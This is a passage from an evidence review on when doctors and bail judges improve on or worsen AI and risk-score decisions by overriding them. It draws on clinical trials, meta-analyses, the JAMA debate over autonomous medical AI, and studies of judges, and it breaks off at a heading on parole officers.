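Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, then sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 60%. The AI also gives 60%, because of the same shadow. If she treats its prediction as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate to about 69%, even though she has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would only reduce its benefit, whereas ignoring the overlap between its evidence and the doctor's can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without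 the AI.

They conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. Radiologists would keep a large role but have few chances to override the AI. This conclusion depends on the AI lacking the patient's history. Patient histories are hard to collect for training, for legal and practical reasons, but an AI that could use them would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

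#### Overrides in a working hospital system

Radiologists might use AI differently when real patients depend on them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it flagged one, they rejected the finding in 30% of cases in the first year and 12% in the second.

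The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The records don't show which, because they contain no independent verdict on most scans. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring but wouldn't reveal a small number of missed clots.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. If they were seeing similar patients, at least some of them must have been badly wrong about when to override. Follow-up scans are only weak evidence of who was right, partly because fewer than 4% of patients had one. When a patient was scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been a mistake,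 or treatment may have dissolved the clot in the meantime.

#### The Swedish mammography trial

The most impressive result for doctors working with AI comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

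This is strong evidence in favour of AI for a health service choosing between the two ways of screening. It provides little evidence about overrides, because the trial had no AI-alone arm. The radiologists may have improved on the AI by dismissing its false alarms, or they may have dismissed some cancers it had found. To find out, researchers would have to compare the AI's own assessment of every mammogram with the same later diagnoses.

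### Loss of skill

Doctors' overrides may also get worse over time if relying on AI weakens their own abilities. The clearest evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video, and Knowable Magazine reports an analysis of 43 trials in which doctors found more polyps with AI than without it.

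Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after getting used to working with it. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for patients they examined without AI.

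The study was not randomised, so healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period could have contributed to the drop. But the drop is large, and doctors who expect the software to mark growths may plausibly search the screen less actively, and may keep doing so when the software is off.

This matters for overrides because a doctor catches an AI's mistakes with the same skills she uses to diagnose without it. If the software fails to mark a growth, she will find it only by searching for herself. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor corrects six of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrides four of its right answers. Together they get 92 cases right. If her skills fade so that she corrects only three mistakes and still wrongly overrides four right answers, the total drops to 89, which is worse than the AI alone. A hospital that measured her overrides at that point would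 have good reason to restrict them, even though the AI had helped cause the decline in her skills. She would also be less able to work without the AI if it broke down.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that having doctors form their own view first might help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Nobody has shown that it preserves skills, and it takes more of the doctor's time. A hospital that expects to need doctors' unaided judgement in ten years might still consider it worthwhile.

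### From written cases to patients

In most of these trials, a doctor reads a summary written by another doctor. Someone has already asked the patient the right questions, examined them, ordered tests and decided which results to include. Goh and colleagues caution that their results don't justify letting AI diagnose without a doctor, partly because the written cases leave out this work.

Written cases also remove most of the private information that could justify an override. The doctor reads the same page as the AI, so the doctor can't notice that a patient is paler than last week or seems afraid of her husband. Comparisons based on them probably underestimate what a doctor adds. They may also underestimate the harm from overrides, because a patient's manner can mislead a doctor as a charming candidate misleads an interviewer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated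 Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to practice, in which doctors received spoken suggestions while questioning a simulated patient. It too found signs of over-reliance.

Outside the laboratory, doctors may not use the AI. A British trial gave general practices stethoscopes that use AI to look for signs of heart disease. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the stethoscopes did not significantly increase diagnoses of heart failure, mainly because many doctors didn't use them consistently. Diagnoses were more frequent when doctors did use them, but they may have done so when they already suspected a problem.

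#### The Kenyan trial

The most informative trial in ordinary practice took place in 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. Half used AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o on the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Officers could ignore the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) had reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with almost the same tool.

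The records improved in the trial as well. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes as a whole when the officer had used AI. But the patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

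Several factors could explain the gap between records and outcomes. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover within two weeks anyway, so better treatment can prevent few failures. These clinics already audited their staff, which left less room for improvement. The AI also receives only what the officer types, and it may be easier to get officers to write fuller notes than to change how they treat patients. For instance, they prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs no more accurately with the AI.

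Another possible reason is that officers often didn't take the advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The panel must therefore have judged at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures from the advice unjustified, even if it thought the same of every case of full compliance.

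This is some of the best evidence of bad overrides in real medical practice. But if the panel worked from written records, it couldn't consider anything the officer hadn't recorded, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. The trial also didn't show that following the warnings more often would have made patients healthier. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

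Small average effects can also hide rare cases that matter greatly to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit at which an officer named Njeri, prompted by the AI, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri believes the child would have gone home undiagnosed without the AI. A trial that counted treatment failures over 14 days might well have missed this benefit. The AI couldn't have found the defect alone, because someone had to listen to the infant's chest.

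## Reviews that pool the experiments, and the argument for AI alone

A single trial's result may depend on its particular tool, task or group of doctors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reduced this problem by pooling only experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

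They used a measure called Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by the amount that scores typically vary. If scores on a task typically vary by 10 percentage points, a g of −0.5 means an average score 5 points lower.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
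| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did much better with an AI than without one, but the pair did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 0.64 estimate of how much AI helps people may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which it helps. They found no such signs for the comparison between the pair and the better of the human or AI alone.

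The figure of −0.54 is the most relevant to overrides because it compares the human-AI pair with the model alone, and so estimates how much accuracy is lost by giving people the final say. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either one alone.

One group of experiments produced both results. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% with the AI, so they would have gained four percentage points by following it in every case. The same researchers also asked people to classify photographs of birds, using the same interface and another AI that was right 73% of the time. On this task, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

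The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 cases in both tasks, so people had the same number to correct. They must have corrected at least 17 in the bird task, but in the hotel review task they replaced more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to be better or worse than the AI, and the tasks where people outperform it may differ in other ways.

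The human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), which is what most overrides involve. The pair did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although that figure comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

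The results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Real differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for 98% of that variation. The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a hospital might reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy if she prevents a few disastrous errors.

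The review's search covered January 2020 to June 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the review includes almost nothing on similar models, let alone their much stronger successors. AI now does better than people at many more tasks, so if the pattern in the table still holds, giving people the final say lowers accuracy on more tasks than it did then.

### Reviews of clinical studies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found a similar result. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI rarely did better than the better of the two alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they first judged the case without it, and juniors gained more than seniors. Reluctance to abandon an opinion could explain both patterns, although juniors may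 also gain more because they have more room to improve.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that doctors using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone in studies that tested both. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think these conclusions are too pessimistic, because most experiments give people no way to find out when the AI is reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, had no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions where people were told the right answer after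 each case.

With this feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Perhaps explanations help only once people have seen which ones tend to accompany wrong answers. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 effects and is also compatible with no benefit. None of the experiments randomised whether people got feedback, and Berger, Burton and colleagues accept that only experiments that do so can show that feedback causes the improvement.

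Feedback can also raise the pair's score without making overrides more useful, because a person who learns to agree with the AI every time will match its score but can't exceed it. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

Experiments without such feedback may be a fair test of bail judges and doctors, who often work without it because of the selective labels problem. If so, the critique is a reason to collect better feedback before relying on their overrides.

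### Human judgement as an input

Nearly all the experiments in Vaccaro's review let a person see the AI's answer and then decide. The alternative is to collect both answers independently and let a rule combine them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 answers from doctors from an online platform, and gave the same cases to five language models. Doctors and models both ranked their diagnoses by likelihood.

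Under the rule, each doctor or model that lists a diagnosis adds to its score, by an amount equal to their weight divided by the diagnosis's rank on their list. Each model had its own weight, and every doctor had the same weight. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest.

Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a doctor has a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the doctor names only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and the clot scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the combined answer is a clot. If the model had ranked the clot fourth, the clot would have scored 1.375 and the combined answer would have been pneumonia. With these weights, the doctor can change the answer only when the model also ranks her diagnosis highly.

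Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. The five models combined were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but adding even one doctor to them improved the result. Mixed groups did better because doctors and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual doctor had named it.

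These models are now old. A better model leaves fewer mistakes for doctors to correct, so the rule would probably give doctors less weight today. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the study covered only diagnosis from written cases, not treatment.

Even so, the result shows that human judgement can improve an answer without having the final say. A doctor with the final say decides case by case how much her own opinion counts, after seeing the AI's answer. The laboratory experiments suggest that people do this badly. A rule sets the weight of her opinion from past accuracy, so how sure she feels today doesn't affect it. But like any fixed weight, it can't adjust for a broken-leg case.

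*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets. In the first, one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the second, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate.

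The difference comes from the third of cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people with the final say switched to its answer 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with the final say kept their own answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. People with the final say therefore rejected most bad advice, but mainly because they rejected most advice, whether it was right or wrong.

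In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 of these disagreements and wrong in about 13. By those averages, people with the final say would get about 18 of the 34 right, while tie-breakers would get about 21, the same as following the AI every time. So the evidence that independent human judgement beats a human final say is good, but this comparison gives much less reason to think that independent judgement beats the AI alone. The tie-break procedure also benefits from a second person's opinion, which the final-say approach lacks.

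### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla used some of this research to argue in the medical journal JAMA that doctors will soon make AI's decisions worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes the following argument:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend and managing chronic disease.
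2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. Doctors who stay involved to correct AI's errors are therefore likely to make care worse, and AI alone is likely to provide the best care at these tasks.

They expect AI to be ready to do some medical work, and maybe much of it, without a doctor by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. His point is a reason to check the evidence instead of dismissing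 it, though the conflict of interest still matters.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and so has an interest in the question, takes the opposite view. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that doctors have to stay in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He is objecting to treating the five tasks as the whole of care, which doesn't show that doctors' overrides make those tasks more accurate.

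#### Is AI better alone?

There is strong evidence that AI outperforms most doctors on written cases. In one comparison cited in the essay and described by Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Some of these comparisons handicap the doctors. In a test of a Microsoft system on 56 difficult cases, the doctors could not use colleagues, textbooks or the internet. But newer models are better still, and few of the critics dispute AI's advantage on written cases. Robert Wachter, whose book on AI in medicine the essay criticises, agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will often do better than doctors when someone has already selected the facts.

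The dispute is about who selects the facts given to the AI. A critique published alongside Prasad's article cites a study of 2,400 real patients in which models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves. Wachter points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed less accurately when members of the public described the case than when it received a prepared summary. In a response that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing somebody else's illness, and that a person with the worst headache of their life would not call it a "bad headache". That is a fair criticism, but real patients may also leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters.

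Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a Google system that experts rated above doctors at drawing out patients' complaints, though the patients were actors. Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, then a doctor with access to that recommendation saw the patient and made their own. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is close to a direct test of overrides with real patients, but the doctors may not have read the AI's advice, and the study compared the quality of recommendations, not patients' outcomes.

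#### Do reviewers lower its accuracy?

The pooled data are the best support for this claim. Vaccaro's review found an average effect of −0.54, as the essay predicts, and Liu's review of clinical studies also supports the claim. The arithmetic of overrides suggests that the problem will grow as models become more accurate, because a reviewer will have to be better at telling a model's errors from its correct decisions to improve on it.

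But the essay treats an average result almost as a general rule. The experiments varied greatly, and some people did improve on an AI that was better than they were. According to Medical Economics, the essay itself acknowledges recent studies in which doctors matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. A doctor who overrode the AI only in such cases could still make the final decisions more accurate.

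The essay also compares medicine with chess, where computers alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor may have information that the computer lacks, while a chess player sees nothing on the board that the computer doesn't. Most of the pooled experiments weren't designed to measure how much that private information helps.

#### Would patients do better without a doctor?

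The pooled data don't settle this because they mostly measure accuracy, and better answers don't always lead to better health. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, makes this objection using the Kenyan trial, where better records didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. That trial didn't test AI alone, so it provides little evidence about whether AI would have done better or worse without a clinician. But it does show why AI's better performance on written cases is weak evidence about patients' health. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience. These will be hard to run because liability rules, regulation and payment systems limit testing of AI without a doctor.

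Other critics think accuracy is the wrong test for some of a doctor's work. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman think a person must weigh a patient's circumstances and answer for the treatment even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. Wachter similarly thinks the essay neglects what doctors do for patients besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that these contributions must outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping doctors involved. The trade-off is real but smaller than they suggest if a doctor can discuss the options with the patient without being free to change the diagnosis.

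The pooled data are evidence against letting a doctor see the AI's answer and then overrule it at will. They don't show that doctors' own diagnoses are worthless. Zöller and colleagues found that adding doctors' independent answers still improved the results of models that were better than most of the doctors. A clinic could therefore take away the doctor's final say and still ask for her diagnosis, as long as it checked with each new model whether her answer still improved the result.

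## Judges who override risk scores

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on risk scores because court records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Researchers who run diagnostic experiments usually avoid it because they know the right answer to every case.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 miss a court date or are arrested again. Releasing 80 people by risk score instead would have freed 70 of the same defendants, plus ten whom the judge detained. Nine of the 70 missed court or were rearrested, so the total under the score would have been between nine and 19, compared with the judge's 12. Nobody can find out the exact number because the other ten were in jail.

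The judge may have detained the ten because she noticed something worrying that the score leaves out. If so, they were more likely to get into trouble than released defendants with similar scores, and assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike makes the score look better than it is.

In the best-known early study of the problem, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42% without more crime. But they compared the algorithm with judges working alone, so their result doesn't show what happens when judges see a score and can override it.

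### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Angelova and colleagues studied that question in the bail court described earlier, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Without further assumptions, these records show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The share is 0% if every detained defendant would have got into trouble if released, and 98% if none would have.

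The researchers could narrow this range because chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. The court sits day and night with judges on a rota, so people arrested at the same time and place go before whoever is on duty. If one judge released everyone who scored below a certain cut-off, these people would be a fair sample of all defendants below it, including the kind stricter judges detain. Their misconduct rate would therefore estimate the rate for the whole group.

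Judges don't always release everyone below a cut-off, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. For each cut-off, they plot every judge's release rate for people below it against the misconduct rate among those she released. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of these people see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. Doing this for many cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's own release rate.

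The estimate would be wrong if the true relationship bends as the release rate approaches 100%. But many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far. The researchers also tried a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best and worst cases for everyone else. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

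### How the judges did

The algorithm recommended release for 84.5% of defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 13.8% of this group would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released them all. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested. When they compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, the researchers find that judges' discretion raised such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the average rate. They estimate that automating the decisions would have prevented about 300 incidents a year without detaining more people.

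The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of six points, so the true share could plausibly be just under 80%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance, meaning a lottery that released the same number of people. Such a lottery would on average produce the misconduct rate of all defendants, which they put at 14.7%. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be just over 40%.

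They add that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would have been free, the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people arrested.

The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues still find that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

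The differences between judges seem to reflect skill as well as luck. When a judge's estimated misconduct rate in early cases was one point above the algorithm's, her rate in later cases averaged about 0.7 points above it. But the researchers warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, so it would be hard to give authority only to skilled reviewers.

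### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They set a generous threshold, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she does worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Even so, the high-skill group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5 points.

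The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts in the formula. For instance, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than others with the same score. Years of experience, political party and legal training were not clearly linked to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

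The researchers then used a method similar to the one in Goldberg's study of psychologists. For each group, they built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts in the formula, and they estimated how those predicted decisions would have turned out. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they made good use of private information.

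Low-skill judges seem to have used private information badly. They were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though these facts predict misconduct.

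It is less clear what the high-skill judges noticed. Adding private facts from the reports to the model explained almost none of their advantage, though this estimate is imprecise. They probably learned little from meeting defendants, because judges in this court generally decide from the report before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race. But the sample is small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

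Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were about 13 points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, a judge who orders them will get better results even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. That would be a reason to let her set the conditions of release, but not to let her override the score when deciding whom to release.

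#### A violent arrest in another case

Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges' release rates changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The judge was usually not the one who had released that person, and such arrests are rare, so the case gave very little information about the next defendant. Even so, judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and were back to normal by the fourth. Low-skill judges' rates fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed.

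The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the additional people detained. The misconduct rate among those released barely changed, which suggests that the extra caution did little good, but this estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so there may have been a real benefit. The speed with which the effect faded is stronger evidence of overreaction, because if judges had learned something about risk from the arrest, they would have had no reason to forget it within a few days.

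#### Bias, noise or overconfidence

Judges who give too much weight to an out-of-state address are biased towards detention. Their reaction to another person's arrest is mainly noise, because it lasts only a few shifts, but it also contains bias. After such an arrest, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

Noise is probably the larger problem. Low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points. A model of their decisions that included both the formula's facts and the private facts in the reports accounted for only 1.0 of those points. The other 2.5 came from decisions the model didn't predict, though some of these could still reflect a consistent reaction to details that nobody coded, such as the wording of a charge.

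The study doesn't show whether the judges were overconfident. Its survey covered which facts mattered to them, but not how accurate they thought they were. A judge who overrides a better algorithm may overrate herself, but she may also underrate the algorithm or never learn which of the people she detained were harmless. The finding that experience made no difference fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need feedback to develop skill. A judge who detains more people after a violent arrest may also be less sure of herself than usual.

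### Why a Wisconsin trial favoured the judge

The trial in Dane County seems to contradict these results, because always following the score there would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed the selective labels problem differently, by randomising whether the judge saw the recommendation.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Because of the randomisation, about the same number in each, say 750, would stay out of trouble without cash bail. If the judge releases 560 of these people when she doesn't see the recommendations and 580 when she does, the recommendations have spared 20 people unnecessary bail. The researchers can observe both numbers and don't need to know the 750, because it cancels out.

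No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results that score-only decisions could have had, given the data. The outcome is unknown only when the score recommended release and the judge set bail. In most disagreements, the score recommended bail and the judge released the person, so the researchers could see what happened afterward.

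| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855, from 62 judges | 1,891 first-arrest cases |
| Decision | Release or detention | Release without payment, or cash bail |
| Outcome | A missed court date or a new arrest | A new arrest, in the main results |
| Algorithm's release rate | Matched to each judge's | The score's own, usually stricter than the judge's |
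| Unknown outcomes | Estimated from lenient judges | Best and worst cases |
| Result for the algorithm alone | More accurate than 90% of judges | More unnecessary bail than under the judge |

The release rate is probably the most important difference. A score that recommends bail for more people will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants better than the judge. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested if released. A judge who sets bail for 20 people, including eight of the 25, makes 12 unnecessary bail orders and misses 17 future arrests. Following a score that recommends bail for 40 people, including 18 of the 25, results in 22 unnecessary orders and seven missed arrests. Both approaches produce 29 errors, and the score's selections are slightly more accurate (45% would be arrested if released, compared with 40% of the judge's), but the score leads to 10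 more unnecessary bail orders.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested how the result changes with the harm assigned to each error. The evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. If the two are equally bad, the trial can't show whether the judge or the score does better. The score did not clearly do better than the judge at any weighting they tried, and its harsher recommendations would not clearly have prevented more arrests. So the strict cut-off may not be the score's only weakness.

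The algorithms also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its algorithm from local cases and updated it several times. Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score that many American counties use, based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. Dane County's judge may also have been unusually good. Researchers studying a court with 62 judges can see that a few beat the algorithm, but a trial with one judge could happen to involve one of those few.

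Ben-Michael and colleagues make fewer assumptions, so their conclusion is safer but narrower, and they call it an illustration based on interim data. Angelova and colleagues rely on extrapolation, but their study is larger and measures judges' ability to predict misconduct separately from their leniency. Together, the studies suggest that a court should check its own algorithm and cut-off before restricting overrides. Neither study gives much reason to think that judges usually choose the right cases to override. Even in Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judge overrode the score correctly.

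### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

A judge may override a risk score because she sees the risk differently, but she may also be protecting herself. McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that a judge's mistake is visible only if she is lenient and something goes wrong.

Albright studied a Kentucky law that changed this incentive in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Judges there already had a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Just before the change, about 90% of cases were in these categories, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them.

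The highest moderate score was 13 and the lowest high score was 14, so defendants with almost the same risk received different treatment under the new law. Albright compared how decisions changed on each side of this line. Decisions to set no money bail became about 40% more common just below it. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made decisions to set no money bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

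The effect also appeared in cases where the risk level gave judges almost no new information. Among people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors, such as past convictions, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, though judges presumably already knew these people were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong.

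These effects are larger than those in most research on the subject. Dyevre reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Albright's results also fit a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in which seeing a recommendation changes a decision-maker's preferences, so that she follows it too closely. As a remedy, they suggest withholding some recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Dane County. The best policy they found was to show the judge a recommendation only for defendants with many risk factors, but the estimated gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

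Public pressure can also make judges follow an algorithm more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Judges may follow a recommendation only when it protects them from political criticism, so a fall in overrides doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

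If fear of blame causes some harsh overrides, showing judges their error rates may not prevent those overrides. A judge can know that a defendant is low-risk and still detain him because nobody will notice if the detention was unnecessary. A recommendation to release gives her some protection from blame, and a court could strengthen that protection by making clear that it won't blame judges for following the recommendation.

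### Parole officers who change the level of supervision

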